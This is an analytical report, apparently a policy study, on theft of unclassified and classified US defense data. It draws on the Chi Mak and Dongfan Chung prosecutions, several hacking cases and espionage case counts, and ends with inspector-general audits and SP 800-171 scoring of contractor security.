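The disputes over the papers also limit what Mak's case can prove. If much of their content was on sale to anyone, China would have gained little from the disc, and the case is a poor example of valuable technology escaping through weak rules. The evidence of what China wanted is better. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Agent Sentenced to Over 24 Years in Prison* (2008), Mak's contacts in China gave him lists of the defense information they sought, some of it about nuclear-powered submarines. The lists included instructions to take part in seminars and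 put what he learned on discs. Whoever wrote them evidently thought that material circulating among naval engineers was worth collecting.

### The papers under Chung's house

Chung's collection was far larger. He had worked for Rockwell and Boeing for most of his career, mainly calculating stresses on the front section of the space shuttle's body. Agents found his name in Mak's address books, and later found a letter in Mak's home in which a Chinese aviation official, Gu Weihao, asked Chung for information about aircraft and the shuttle. The agents searched Chung's house with his consent on September 11, 2006. Judge Susan Graber (2011), in *USA v. Dongfan Chung*, put the total at more than 300,000 pages of Boeing and Rockwell documents, about 250,000 of them in binders in an unfinished storage space beneath the house. Their subjects included the shuttle, the Delta IV rocket, the F-15 fighter,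 the B-52 bomber and the Chinook helicopter.

More than 700 of the documents, the best protected in the case, were specifications from the Shuttle Drawing System, a restricted Boeing database. Engineers had to have a password and a need to know to use it, according to *U.S. v. Chung* (2009), Judge Carney's ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California after a trial without a jury. The database was export-controlled, and Chung had signed an agreement in 2001 saying he understood this.

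He downloaded more than 500 specifications shortly before a trip to China in September 2002. On over a third of them, he used correction fluid to hide details such as the user name or the date and time. On one, he covered a warning that the document was proprietary and could not be disclosed without permission. He spent much of early 2003 indexing the papers on his home computer, downloaded more that autumn, and went to China again in December. Judge Graber noted that no direct evidence showed what he did there or whether he delivered any of the specifications.

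The evidence of what Chung sent in earlier years is firmer. In the 1980s he wrote to a Chinese aircraft company about 27 manuals he had sent. He attached a list of 24 manuals from the Rockwell division that built the B-1 bomber. Rockwell had restricted those 24 to itself and selected federal agencies, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Boeing Engineer Convicted of Economic Espionage* (2009). Chung also gave talks in China on the space shuttle in 2001.

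Chung told agents that he was writing a book and that his supervisor, William Novak, had let him keep the papers. Novak did not remember giving permission. He testified that when the shuttle group moved to a smaller building in 1999, he had told engineers to put obsolete papers in designated dumpsters and box up the rest for secure storage. He also said that people occasionally took work home for a few days to finish an assignment. Other Boeing engineers agreed that they could take documents home temporarily, but never permanently. A guard who found a few drawings in Chung's bag would have had trouble telling whether he meant to bring them back.

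### The six documents charged as trade secrets

Judge Carney convicted Chung on economic espionage counts that involved only six documents from the 300,000 pages. The offence was possessing stolen trade secrets with intent to benefit China, so the government did not have to prove that he had delivered them.

Four of the six documents concerned a phased array antenna that Boeing hoped would replace the shuttle's dish. Two were lists of the tasks and working hours needed to install it, and two were slide presentations that included its specifications. The other two documents described technology for the Delta IV rocket. On appeal, Chung did not deny that the rocket documents contained trade secrets, so Judge Graber only had to decide whether there was enough evidence that the antenna documents contained them too.

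Boeing's engineers had presented much of the slides' content at a NASA conference attended by competitors, but they had not disclosed how many elements, or individual antenna units, the design used. Emad Farag, a Boeing engineer, testified that rivals could infer from this number that Boeing could install the antenna without an active cooling system, and could learn something about the company's efficiency and costs. Judge Graber held that the undisclosed number was enough to make the slides secret. The lists of hours were valuable because a competitor could use them to see where Boeing was slow and underbid it there.

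Judge Graber then accepted Boeing's measures to protect all four documents as reasonable, though none of the documents was kept locked up. Guards checked identification at the entrance, and Boeing reserved the right to search employees' belongings and cars. It trained staff not to share documents with outsiders and made them sign confidentiality agreements. It had marked the two slide presentations as proprietary, but not the two lists.

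Nearly all of these measures applied to the whole plant, so a parts catalogue would have had the same guards and confidentiality agreements. Companies can fail the standard. The Ninth Circuit had once refused to protect a company's job manuals, which staff could take home without being told that they were secret. But Boeing met it even though its precautions had not stopped an employee from filling the space under his house with its papers. The ruling sets a low bar for a company deciding how much to spend on security. The company must take enough care to show that it regarded the information as secret, which requires much less than keeping a determined insider from removing it.

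The choice of documents is also odd for anyone trying to learn what harmed national defense. NASA decided against putting the antenna on the shuttle, and Farag testified about Boeing's competitors, not China's armed forces. The government did not claim that the shuttle specifications were trade secrets, although Boeing had guarded them more closely. At trial, it used a State Department official's certificate that the antenna and rocket documents contained export-controlled data, without giving the defense a chance to question him. The government conceded that this was a mistake, but Judge Graber found it harmless because economic espionage does not depend on whether data is export-controlled.

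### Whether either man took classified documents

Neither man was charged with taking or passing on classified documents. Prosecutors did say, though, that Mak had copied classified documents from Power Paragon's safe and illegally kept the copies in his office cubicle, according to the Los Angeles Times. They also said he had taken home papers marked "NOFORN", which means foreigners may not see them. The Los Angeles Times described those papers as sensitive, not classified, and the Navy also uses the marking on some unclassified material. Witham testified that company policy strictly forbade taking documents home, and seemed surprised to hear that three of the company's engineers had described taking NOFORN papers home as common practice.

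The New York Sun wrote that nearly all of the documents at issue were unclassified, and The Washington Times (2007) reported that home searches had uncovered mostly sensitive but unclassified information. It is well established that the two papers Mak tried to export were unclassified, but not that he took nothing else. If prosecutors were right about the cubicle, the rules for classified documents failed to stop an insider from copying them, though prosecutors did not say that those copies had left the building.

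The main evidence of classified material in Chung's case is a letter he wrote in 1985 to Chen Qinan, a manager at a Chinese aviation trading company. Chung offered information about the space shuttle and acknowledged that such information was "classified as secret". The letter is better evidence that he intended to pass on classified information than that his binders contained any. Some shuttle information was classified, since the shuttle flew secret missions for the Defense Department that year. But Chung did not identify any document, and he may have wanted to impress Chen. His statement is also too broad to be true of the whole shuttle program, much of which NASA carried out in public.

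No sentencing guideline covers the crime of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, so Judge Carney used the one for gathering national defense information. On appeal, Chung argued that this guideline applied only to classified material and that he had possessed no government-classified information. Judge Graber did not contradict the second claim, but replied that the guideline has two categories, top secret and everything else, and that even an espionage conviction does not require a document to be marked secret. For that conviction, the information must relate to national defense and must not be public, and the offender must intend to help a foreign country or harm the United States.

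The court sentenced Chung to 188 months in prison. Under the borrowed guideline, his unclassified papers counted as heavily as papers marked Secret would have. Unclassified data was much less protected from theft than classified data, but stealing it did not obviously lead to a lighter sentence.

### What the clearances did

Chung held a Secret clearance from 1973 to 2002, according to the District Court's ruling. Judge Carney also wrote that Mak had used a security clearance to pass naval technology to China, but did not give the clearance's level. Both men were naturalized US citizens, so they could lawfully read export-controlled data at work.

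Chung kept his clearance for at least 17 years after he began corresponding with Chinese aviation officials about what he could supply. The vetting behind a clearance is supposed to detect such contact, but it did not detect his. Most of what he took did not require a clearance. He downloaded more shuttle specifications between September and November 2003, after his clearance had ended, when he was back at Boeing as a contractor helping to study the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, so the database evidently did not require one either.

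It is harder to say whether the rules for classified information kept classified papers out of Chung's binders. He held a clearance and hoarded paper for decades, but ended up with no marked documents. Safes, inventories and the risk of a search may have deterred him, or he may equally have had little classified work to do. The 1985 letter suggests that he at least thought about the difference, since he also told Chen that he had only partial information on a helicopter's structure because the Defense Department controlled it.

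### The same papers under the rules of 2026

Today's rules would treat much of this material as CUI, but deciding which of the two men's documents qualify takes some guesswork, because the courts did not always need to establish who each document was made for.

| Material | Likely status in 2026 | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet Electric Drive paper | CUI, as export-controlled data from a Navy project | Whether the conference talks had made it public |
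| Solid-state switch paper | CUI if the work was for the Navy | Managers who saw nothing sensitive in it might not have marked it |
| DD(X) proposal | CUI in the Navy's hands | The company's own copy might be CUI only where it used Navy data |
| Shuttle specifications | CUI, as export-controlled data made for NASA | The Defense Department's contract clause would not apply |
| Antenna lists and slides | CUI in NASA's hands | Boeing's copies might be purely proprietary |
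| Delta IV documents | CUI if made for a government customer | Boeing may have made them at its own expense |
| B-1, F-15, B-52 and Chinook papers | Mostly CUI | The government may have released some of the older ones |

Boeing's best protected documents were about the space shuttle, a civilian program, so the Defense Department's security clause and CMMC would not cover them. For now, their protection would depend on NASA's own contract terms, or on whether Boeing kept them on a network that also held Defense Department data.

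If SP 800-171 had applied to everything, though, its logging requirements would probably have helped most against Chung. A stress analyst who pulls over 500 specifications from a restricted database just before flying to China stands out in the logs, provided that someone reviews them and knows about the trip. Cleared companies must now run an insider-threat program, which is supposed to connect such facts. Chung would still have been a difficult case for it, because he did some of the downloading as a contractor whose clearance had ended.

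Paper documents would be a bigger problem. Chung took the 250,000 pages in his binders from plants where guards already had the right to search bags and cars, which the CUI rules don't require. A colleague would still have no easy way to know which papers had not been returned.

Most of the other requirements deal with outsiders. Both men had valid logins, so requiring a second proof of identity would not have stopped them. Approved cloud services and malware protection would have made no difference. Screening might have caught one of them, but the government had already cleared both. An outside CMMC assessor would have checked Boeing's controls, but not its employees' homes.

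According to the indictment, Mak and his wife stored the documents at home and selected from them there before copying anything to disc. Blocking removable drives at Power Paragon would not have stopped them from using a computer at home. Mak had also helped write the papers that led to his conviction, and no access rule can sensibly keep an author from his own work. Chung's lectures in China show that an engineer can also take a good deal of knowledge out of the building in his head.

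The 2026 rules would have affected the arguments at Mak's trial more than his opportunities to take documents. If Power Paragon had put a CUI marking and an export warning on the papers and sent them for review before the symposium, his lawyers could hardly have argued that he believed he was free to send them. He might also have hesitated, though Chung's use of correction fluid suggests that a warning does little to deter someone who has already decided to take documents.

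Classifying the Quiet Electric Drive paper would have changed more. Power Paragon would have had to keep it on an authorized system, and Mak could not have presented it at an open symposium or lawfully kept a copy at home. The naval engineers at that symposium would also have lost access to the paper and the exchange of ideas that the conference was held for.

### Charging choices and the limits of two cases

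Both cases fit the claim that valuable unclassified data is exposed, but this may be partly because of how prosecutors choose charges. Trials over classified documents are difficult to run. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge approve unclassified summaries of secret evidence, but an agency may still prefer dropping a charge to confirming in open court what a foreign government has obtained. Export and trade secret charges avoid much of this difficulty. If prosecutors prefer them wherever possible, court records will overstate how common thefts of unclassified data are relative to thefts of classified data.

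After Mak's arrest, anonymous officials compared the damage to that done by John Walker, who sold Navy codes to the Soviet Union for 17 years. But the first indictment accused Mak and his relatives only of failing to register as foreign agents. It replaced an earlier charge over government documents, according to the Los Angeles Times (2006). According to the Washington Times, prosecutors retreated from spying charges because the searches had turned up mostly unclassified material. The government could instead have been protecting secrets, but that explanation has less support, because prosecutors talked openly at trial about classified copies in Mak's cubicle and still brought no charge over them.

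Prosecutors evidently charged Chung with what they could prove. In 2008 the Department of Justice announced eight counts of economic espionage, covering the C-17 military transport aircraft as well as the shuttle and the rocket, and it later dropped two. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that his was the first economic espionage case to reach trial since Congress passed the law in 1996, and that six others had settled. (Prosecutors have since used the same law against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer.) Because the law was largely untested and the charges could go back only five years, it made sense for prosecutors to choose six documents that Boeing's engineers could explain, even if other papers in the house mattered more to China.

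Some prosecutions do involve classified evidence. Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had worked on the B-2 stealth bomber, was charged under both the Espionage Act and export law for supplying China with data on the B-2 and other classified projects. His conviction shows that spies among contractors sometimes take classified data. Judge McKeown wrote the Ninth Circuit's opinion on his appeal.

The Mak and Chung cases show that trusted employees of cleared companies were able to take controlled but unclassified papers, in Chung's case for decades, but not how often this happens or whether such data leaks more readily than classified data. Even the two men's own thefts are only partly known. Agents said that Mak had confessed in an unrecorded interview to sending defense technology to China for two decades, which he denied at trial. If the agents were right, the disc was only the last of many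 deliveries, and no court has established what the others contained. Judge Carney wrote when he sentenced Mak that the full extent of the damage would never be known.

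## Records of network intrusions and counts of espionage cases

Chi Mak and Dongfan Chung had permission to read the papers they took from their employers. Hackers must break in from outside, so their thefts are better evidence of how well contractors protect their networks. Some of the documented intrusions are also more recent than the two engineers' cases and happened after the Defense Department began requiring SP 800-171, its main security standard for unclassified data.

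### Su Bin and the C-17 files

Su Bin, a Chinese citizen who ran an aviation business with an office in Canada, spent more than five years helping two Chinese military officers steal data from American aircraft companies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*, he pleaded guilty in March 2016 to conspiring to hack into protected computers and illegally export military data, and was sentenced to 46 months in prison.

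Su's main job was to choose what to steal. One of the officers would break into a company's network and email Su a list of the files he could reach. Su marked the ones worth having, the officer copied them, and Su translated some of them into Chinese. In January 2010, Su sent back a 1,467-page list on which he had highlighted 146 files and folders. He and the officers also wrote reports for the intelligence department of the Chinese army's general staff on what they had obtained.

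Their best-known target was Boeing's C-17, a large military transport plane. *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*, by Kidwell, the historian of the Air Force's investigative office, puts the theft at more than 630,000 files. Courthouse News took the same number from the criminal complaint, along with a total of 65 gigabytes. But The Register (2014) attributed both figures to the hackers themselves, and at sentencing prosecutors cited one officer's claim to have stolen 85,000 files on the C-17. People have a reason to exaggerate when reporting to whoever pays them, so the true volume is uncertain.

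There is better evidence about the labels. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) describes several of the stolen documents:

- Many of the C-17 "technical orders", the Air Force's official manuals, carried a statement limiting them to the Defense Department and its US contractors. The State Department confirmed that one of them contained technical data under the ITAR.
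- A training presentation on the missile launcher of the F-22 fighter carried an export warning and the words "EDO Proprietary Information", after the company that made the launcher.
- A flight test plan for the F-35 fighter was marked as the proprietary information of Lockheed Martin and its partners.

None of these labels is a classification marking, and Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014) reported no evidence that the C-17 data included classified information. Su's reports on what prosecutors called only "Project A" are harder to interpret. He wrote that his group had obtained "secret data" on it, and that the material had the highest classification of any US military documents they had seen. Like Chung's 1985 letter, this may have been a sales pitch, since Su hoped to profit from the files. Prosecutors quoted the reports to show that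 he knew he was working for the Chinese military, not that the data was classified.

Kidwell writes that much of the stolen information was not classified, sensitive or export-controlled, but that together it allowed the Chinese to reverse-engineer many aircraft components, though she does not name them. The court filing measures the loss only by what it took to produce the documents. The F-35 test plan had taken almost 60,000 hours of work. Colonel Amanda Myers, who directed the C-17 program, estimated that just seven of the technical orders had cost at least $1.5 million. Su's own expert, who had not read them, put the figure at about $742,000. Neither estimate measures what the files were worth to China, and Su seems to have had trouble selling them. Nextgov quotes an email in which he complained that "they are too stingy."

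The C-17 thefts happened several years before the Defense Department's contract clause on network security, so they are weak evidence of how well the current rules work. But Lockheed Martin and EDO did restrict who could log in and enter their buildings, and they had employees sign confidentiality agreements. The prime contractors shared their work with partners and subcontractors, so prosecutors could not always tell which company's network a file had come from. Sharing also lets a hacker look for the company that protects a file least.

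### An Australian subcontractor with F-35 data

One such company, an Australian aerospace engineering firm with about 50 employees, was "four levels of subcontracting down" from the main contractors, according to iTnews' *Hacked Aussie defence firm lost fighter jet, bomb, ship plans*. A hacker broke into its network in July 2016, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, did not learn of it until November. SecurityWeek's *F-35 Stealth Fighter Data Stolen in Australia Defence Hack* reports that the hacker took about 30 gigabytes of data restricted under the ITAR, including material on the F-35 and the P-8 surveillance aircraft.

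The hacker did not need much skill. He got in through a server connected to the internet, and other services on the network still had the default passwords "admin" and "guest". Investigators believed he belonged to a state or a similarly capable group. A company can follow export law and still be easy to hack. This firm had passed a vetting process for work on ITAR projects, although an official of the directorate said the vetting was not particularly thorough.

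Christopher Pyne, the Australian minister for defence industry, said the stolen data was commercial, unclassified and not dangerous in military terms. But the United States restricts such data under the ITAR because of its military use. Either Pyne was playing down the loss, or the ITAR control a good deal of harmless material, or both.

Lockheed Martin and the Pentagon had offered similar reassurance about the F-35 in 2009, saying that hackers had stolen no classified information on the plane. The Conversation's *Hacking the secrets of Australia's Joint Strike Fighter* argues that the statement may have been technically correct but was still a problem, because information can be sensitive without being classified.

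### The Navy contractor hacked in 2018

In January and February 2018, hackers stole 614 gigabytes from a company working for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Newport, Rhode Island. Investigators blamed the Guangdong province branch of China's Ministry of State Security, the civilian spy agency. The theft is the strongest example of valuable data being kept on an unclassified network, but it is also one of the hardest to check, because the Washington Post's *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare* relied on unnamed American officials, who did not identify the company.

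The hackers took material on a project called Sea Dragon, including plans for a supersonic missile that submarines could fire at ships. They also took signals and sensor data, information from submarine radio rooms about cryptographic systems, and the electronic warfare library of the Navy's submarine development unit. The files included details of hundreds of mechanical and software systems.

All of the stolen data came from the contractor's unclassified network. Officials told the New York Times that every stolen document was unclassified, according to Gizmodo's *China Hacked a Navy Contractor and Stole 600GB of Data*. But officials who spoke to the Post said the material would count as classified when aggregated.

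James Stavridis, a retired admiral, told the Post that the electronic warfare library could give China a reasonable idea of how much the United States knew about Chinese radars. An entry for one radar would reveal only that the Navy had studied it, but someone with the whole library could also see which radars were missing and which ones the Navy understood poorly. China might also work out from the sensor data how far away the Navy could detect Chinese submarines.

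The gaps in such a library look like a good reason to classify it as a compilation under Executive Order 13526. A leaked American slide on the hacking of the F-35 may have been classified this way. According to The Conversation, each item on the slide was marked unclassified, but the slide as a whole was marked Secret.

If the officials cited by the Post were right, someone with the authority could have classified the Navy files as a collection before the theft, and the contractor would then have had to keep them on an authorized system. Perhaps no official had ever looked at the contractor's server as a whole. Someone may also have put classified details on the wrong network, since the Defense Department had cited classification when it declined to describe Sea Dragon publicly. Either way, the case is evidence of poor decisions about what to classify as well as weak protection for unclassified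 data.

The theft began just after the deadline for contractors to implement SP 800-171. It is unclear from the Post's article whether this contractor had met the deadline. A Navy spokesman declined to give details. The Pentagon assessed the damage, but its findings are not public.

In October 2018 the secretary of the Navy ordered an outside review of the service's cybersecurity. Bayer, O'Connor and colleagues (2019) conducted 85 interviews and 31 site visits for the *Cybersecurity Readiness Review*. They concluded that the Navy had to protect the intellectual property its rivals wanted, not only what it already protected. They also wrote that the defense industry "continues to hemorrhage critical data", as quoted by Federal News Network. But they described the losses that led to the review as compromises of "classified and sensitive information", so the Navy had lost classified data as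 well. No public account describes those classified losses in nearly the detail of the Post's report.

### The 2022 warning about Russian hackers

In February 2022, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the National Security Agency warned that Russian state hackers had regularly targeted large and small cleared defense contractors since at least January 2020 (CISA, *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Target Cleared Defense Contractor Networks*, 2022). In an accompanying release, CISA (2022) wrote that the companies hacked in the previous two years included some working for the Army, Air Force, Navy, Space Force and intelligence programs.

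The three agencies did not name the companies or give an overall volume. According to a passage of theirs reprinted in DefenceTalk's *Russian State-Sponsored Hackers Obtained Sensitive Data on U.S. Weapons*, the hackers obtained sensitive but unclassified information, along with proprietary and export-controlled technology. Russia could learn from this material when the United States planned to develop and deploy weapons, its vehicles' specifications, and how it intended to build its communications networks. Stolen emails might also help Russia find people to recruit. The agencies expected the hacking to continue because so much sensitive information was available on contractors' unclassified networks.

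Cleared contractors are useful for comparing classified and unclassified data, because the same company often holds both and faces the same attackers. The agencies reported losses of unclassified data from these companies and mentioned no classified losses, as one would expect if keeping classified systems off the public internet works. This is the best evidence in these records that hackers can reach unclassified data more easily, but it is far from conclusive, because the agencies would be unlikely to announce a classified loss in a public warning.

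The agencies' first recommendation was to require a second proof of identity at login. SP 800-171 already required this, and contractors should have been complying for more than four years, but the agencies apparently believed that some still were not.

### What the collections of espionage cases count

Individual intrusions cannot show which kind of data spies steal more often. Several researchers have collected large numbers of cases, but most were studying China or the people who spy, not how the stolen information was labelled.

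*Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists publicly reported cases, and a later edition lists more. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, has built a larger collection. He presented his first findings in The Diplomat's *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US* (2018), and Probe International's *Inside the PRC Intelligence Machine Working on U.S. Soil* (2025) gives a later total for his collection.

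Other collections include spies for any country. To estimate the risk from immigration, the Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, counted people who had committed espionage or related crimes. PERSEREC, a Defense Department research center that studies personnel security, counted only Americans. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a legal study by Kim, randomly sampled cases under the Economic Espionage Act, the law used against Chung.

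| Collection | Period | What it includes | Total | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, earlier edition | Since 2000 | Reported Chinese espionage against the United States, without export smuggling or company lawsuits | 152 cases | 45% of identified actors were Chinese military or government employees, 30% private Chinese citizens |
| CSIS, later edition | Since 2000 | The same, with attention to covert influence | 224 cases | 54% military targets, 29% commercial, 17% other government agencies and politicians |
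| Eftimiades | Findings published from 2018 | Documented Chinese espionage, worldwide in the first findings | 274 cases, later 855 | Half by the Ministry of State Security, almost 30% by the army (later total) |
| Cato | 1990–2019 | Identified spies for any country, including arms export violators | 1,485 people, 276 of them spying for China | Arms export violators over 65.7% of offences against the government |
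| PERSEREC | Since 1947 | Americans who committed espionage-related offences | 209 people | Classic espionage, leaks, acting as a foreign agent, export violations, economic espionage |
| Kim | 1997–2015 | Random sample of Economic Espionage Act cases | 136 cases, 187 defendants | Only charges under this law |

None of these breakdowns separates classified from unclassified information. PERSEREC's categories come closest, but they are based on which law an offender broke, and one person can break several. CSIS's split by target is second-hand, taken from *Commercial Technology Most Often Target of Chinese Spies*, a repost of a summary by Katharina Buchholz at the data company Statista. Even if CSIS had published the split directly, it would not show whether the information was classified, because a military target may hold mostly unclassified data, as the Su Bin case shows, and a commercial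 target may do classified work.

The results depend heavily on which cases are counted. CSIS's earlier edition leaves out 50 cases of smuggling weapons or controlled technology and more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits that US companies brought against Chinese entities. If CSIS had added all of these to its 152 cases, the lawsuits would make up about 86 percent of the total, and nearly all of them would presumably concern unclassified commercial information. CSIS had good reason to exclude the lawsuits, since a lawsuit is only an allegation and may have nothing to do with spying. Still, someone who included them could use CSIS's figures to argue that most of what China steals is unclassified, while someone who left them out would find no clear answer.

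Cato's collection has the opposite problem. The government was the victim in 83.3 percent of its cases, and arms export violators accounted for over 65.7 percent of the offences against the government, or about 55 percent of the whole. These figures are weaker support than they seem for the claim that export-controlled data is the weak point, because they include violations that don't show how well contractors protect their files. The Arms Export Control Act covers guns as well as drawings, and the collection includes people who sold guns to drug cartels. Cato also notes that many of the 84 Iranians on its list had violated the US embargo on Iran.

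The collections also count different things. Cato counts people, so it may list several members of one family for a single plot. CSIS counts cases, and a case could be one stolen document or the 614 gigabytes from the Navy contractor. Eftimiades's first findings included about 60 cases in which people had acted only for commercial benefit, which a stricter definition of espionage might leave out. His total then roughly tripled in about six years. This may be because China was spying more, but prosecutors may also have been charging more people, and Eftimiades had more time to look for cases.

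### Why more unclassified cases would not prove weaker protection

If a perfect list of known cases showed nine thefts of unclassified data for every theft of classified data, the ratio might only reflect how much unclassified data there is. Most defense companies are outside the NISP, and even cleared ones do much of their work on unclassified networks.

In an invented example, contractors hold a million controlled but unclassified files and 10,000 classified ones, and spies steal 1,000 of the unclassified files and 50 of the classified ones. About 95 percent of the stolen files are unclassified, but a classified file is five times as likely to be stolen, because the spies took 0.5 percent of the classified files and only 0.1 percent of the unclassified ones.

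Secrecy also skews the published lists toward unclassified losses. A company that loses unclassified data may have to tell customers, investors or a court, while the government can keep a classified loss secret for decades. The Navy review is a rare official admission of classified losses, but its opening pages do not describe individual incidents. Even the 2018 theft of unclassified files became public only because officials spoke anonymously to reporters.

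Uneven detection could distort the comparison in either direction. A small machine shop may never notice that a hacker has copied its drawings, and the Australian firm's intruder was active for months before the authorities found out. The Navy review, quoted by CyberScoop, concluded that the system of letting companies report their own breaches had "demonstrably failed". This suggests that many thefts of unclassified data are missing from the lists. But someone who copies classified papers by hand may also leave no trace.

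A record of only network intrusions would also lean toward unclassified data because hackers on the internet can rarely reach an isolated classified system, while an employee with a clearance can. Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, argues that insiders remain the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage. If he is right, a count of intrusions leaves out the worst thefts, including those most likely to involve classified material.

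Very few investigations become public cases. Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, said in January 2022 that over 2,000 FBI investigations concerned Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology. The bureau was opening a new counterintelligence case about every 12 hours, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025). At that pace it would open about 730 cases a year, more than three times the number in CSIS's later edition, which covers more than two decades. Many investigations presumably find no crime, but there could still be enough unpublished cases to change any breakdown of the published ones.

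Prosecutors also choose whom to charge and with what. Kim found that Chinese and other Asian defendants in Economic Espionage Act cases were twice as likely to be innocent as defendants of other races. Mulvenon, in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, disputes Kim's methods and argues that nationality, not ethnicity, is the key to understanding the thefts. If prosecutors wrongly suspect one group more often, the number of trade secret charges depends partly on their suspicions as well as on the number of thefts.

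Plea bargains can hide what a spy took. Prosecutors charged Su Bin with stealing trade secrets but agreed not to pursue that charge when he pleaded guilty to a conspiracy involving hacking and export violations. At sentencing, they still argued that at least two of the stolen files were trade secrets. A researcher who sorted cases by conviction would count his under those offenses, but not under trade secret theft.

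### What a fair comparison would need

To compare how well the two kinds of data are protected, a researcher would need to divide the number of thefts of each kind by the amount of that data at risk and the time it was exposed. The number of files would be a crude measure of the amount, because files vary widely in value. Comparing data of similar military or commercial value would be better, though the owners and the government might disagree about that value.

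The researcher would also need to know how often spies tried. If they tried to steal classified data ten times as often as unclassified data but succeeded the same number of times with each, the classified data would be much better protected, because only a tenth as large a share of the attempts on it would have worked. Attempts are harder to count than thefts. If a spy never tries to break into an isolated system because it looks impossible, the protection has worked, but the figures won't include that case.

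Cleared companies that run both classified and unclassified systems are the most promising place to make the comparison. A researcher could count attempts and thefts by hackers and employees at the same companies over the same years. The Defense Department already receives some of the necessary information in contractors' reports of cyber incidents and lost classified material. Officials with access to both sets of reports could at least make a rough estimate.

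Those reports would still miss thefts that nobody had noticed. Searching a random sample of both kinds of system for signs of intruders would help, but it would not reveal what an employee had photocopied or memorized. The researcher would also have to decide whether to count the Navy contractor's files as classified or unclassified, since officials described them as unclassified individually but classified as a collection.

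## Audits and inspections of defense contractors

Counting thefts cannot settle whether unclassified data has weaker protection, partly because nobody knows how often spies tried and failed. Auditors can visit a company and check whether it follows the rules without waiting for a theft.

Audits mainly detect suppliers' neglect of required safeguards. But a hacker who copies an unclassified drawing from a supplier's server may instead have succeeded because the rules didn't require the safeguard that would have stopped him, or because he got past one that was in place. Finding weak rules requires reading them, and the NISP clearly demands more than SP 800-171 does. Records of attacks are needed to determine how often attackers succeed. The cause of a breach matters for policy because a stricter rule does little at companies that ignore the present one.

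### The inspector general's visits

In June 2018 the secretary of defense asked the department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) to check whether contractors were protecting CUI. For DoD OIG's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had defense contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired, the company had no CUI, or it kept its CUI on government systems. They then added one company from an earlier audit, for a total of ten. For one of the ten, they reported only a security incident, so the results on security controls come from nine companies.

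A second team, working on DoD OIG's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022), visited ten universities and companies that did military research. Both teams tested a selection of the 110 requirements in SP 800-171.

| Weakness | 2019 audit (9 contractors tested) | 2022 audit (10 contractors tested) |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts slow to lock after inactivity or failed logins | 8 | Not listed |
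| No second proof of identity at login | 7 | 4, counted together with weak passwords |
| Weak passwords allowed | 7 | See above |
| CUI on removable media unprotected | 6 | 5 |
| Known vulnerabilities not fixed in time | 6 | 3, including failures to look for them |
| Inactive accounts left open | Not listed | 4 |
| System activity not recorded or reviewed | 3 | Not listed |
| Users given more access than their work required | 3 | Not listed |
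| Poor physical security | 2 | 2 |
| Workstation drives not encrypted | Not listed | 2 |

The 2019 count of companies without multifactor authentication may be too low. The summary lists seven, but the detailed account includes nine, two that lacked it on their networks and seven that lacked it on some workstations.

These were basic failings, and the companies were supposed to fix them by the end of 2017. The audits are good evidence that serious gaps existed at companies with a lot of defense business (the nine from the 2019 sample held a total of 3,374 contracts), but weak evidence of how many other companies had the same gaps. Neither group of contractors was chosen at random, and even a random sample of nine companies out of 12,075 would be too small to estimate a national rate.

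Some of the weaknesses the auditors criticized in 2019 were in the rule itself. SP 800-171 requires a limit on failed logins and a lock on idle screens, but lets the company choose the limit and the idle time. The auditors wanted contractors to use the department's own settings, which lock an account after three failed attempts or 15 minutes of inactivity, and passwords of at least 15 characters. The chief information officer's deputy refused to impose these settings, arguing that the government-wide CUI regulation prohibited the department from demanding more than the standard. The auditors disagreed. In 2025, DoD OIG still listed two of the audit's recommendations as open, including one of those he had rejected.

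The auditors also faulted the department's contracting offices for not checking contractors' security before awarding contracts and for not always knowing which contracts involved CUI. DoD OIG concluded that, as a result, the department did not know how much of its information contractors held.

DoD OIG's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) combines these two audits with three others, including one on the protection of the department's artificial intelligence data. The five audits covered 29 contractors between 2018 and 2023 and led to 116 recommendations, of which 24 were still open in October 2023. Missing identity checks or weak passwords, unprotected removable media, and unfixed vulnerabilities each appeared in four of the five audits. DoD OIG had also helped the Justice Department investigate five contractors suspected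 of lying about their security. All five had been slow to find or fix vulnerabilities, and four did not produce and review activity reports. Because these five were chosen for investigation on suspicion, their failures are weak evidence about other contractors.

### From missing requirements to a score

Since late 2020, the department has required contractors with CUI to file a score showing how fully they meet SP 800-171. A company starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it does not meet, depending on how much the gap endangers the network. A plan to fix the gap later does not restore any points. Forty-four requirements can be worth five points, 14 are worth three and 51 are worth one. The deductions add up to 313, so a company that meets none of these requirements scores minus 203. The remaining requirement, a written security plan, has no point value because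 an assessor cannot score a company without one.

A company with many of the failings that auditors found in 2019 might lose points as follows.

| Missing requirement | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Second proof of identity at login | 5 |
| Control of removable media | 5 |
| Scanning for vulnerabilities | 5 |
| Connecting log reviews to investigate suspicious activity | 5 |
| Limiting users to the access their work requires | 3 |
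| Fixing the vulnerabilities found | 1 |
| Minimum password complexity | 1 |
| Limit on failed logins | 1 |
| Lock on idle screens | 1 |
| **Total** | **27** |

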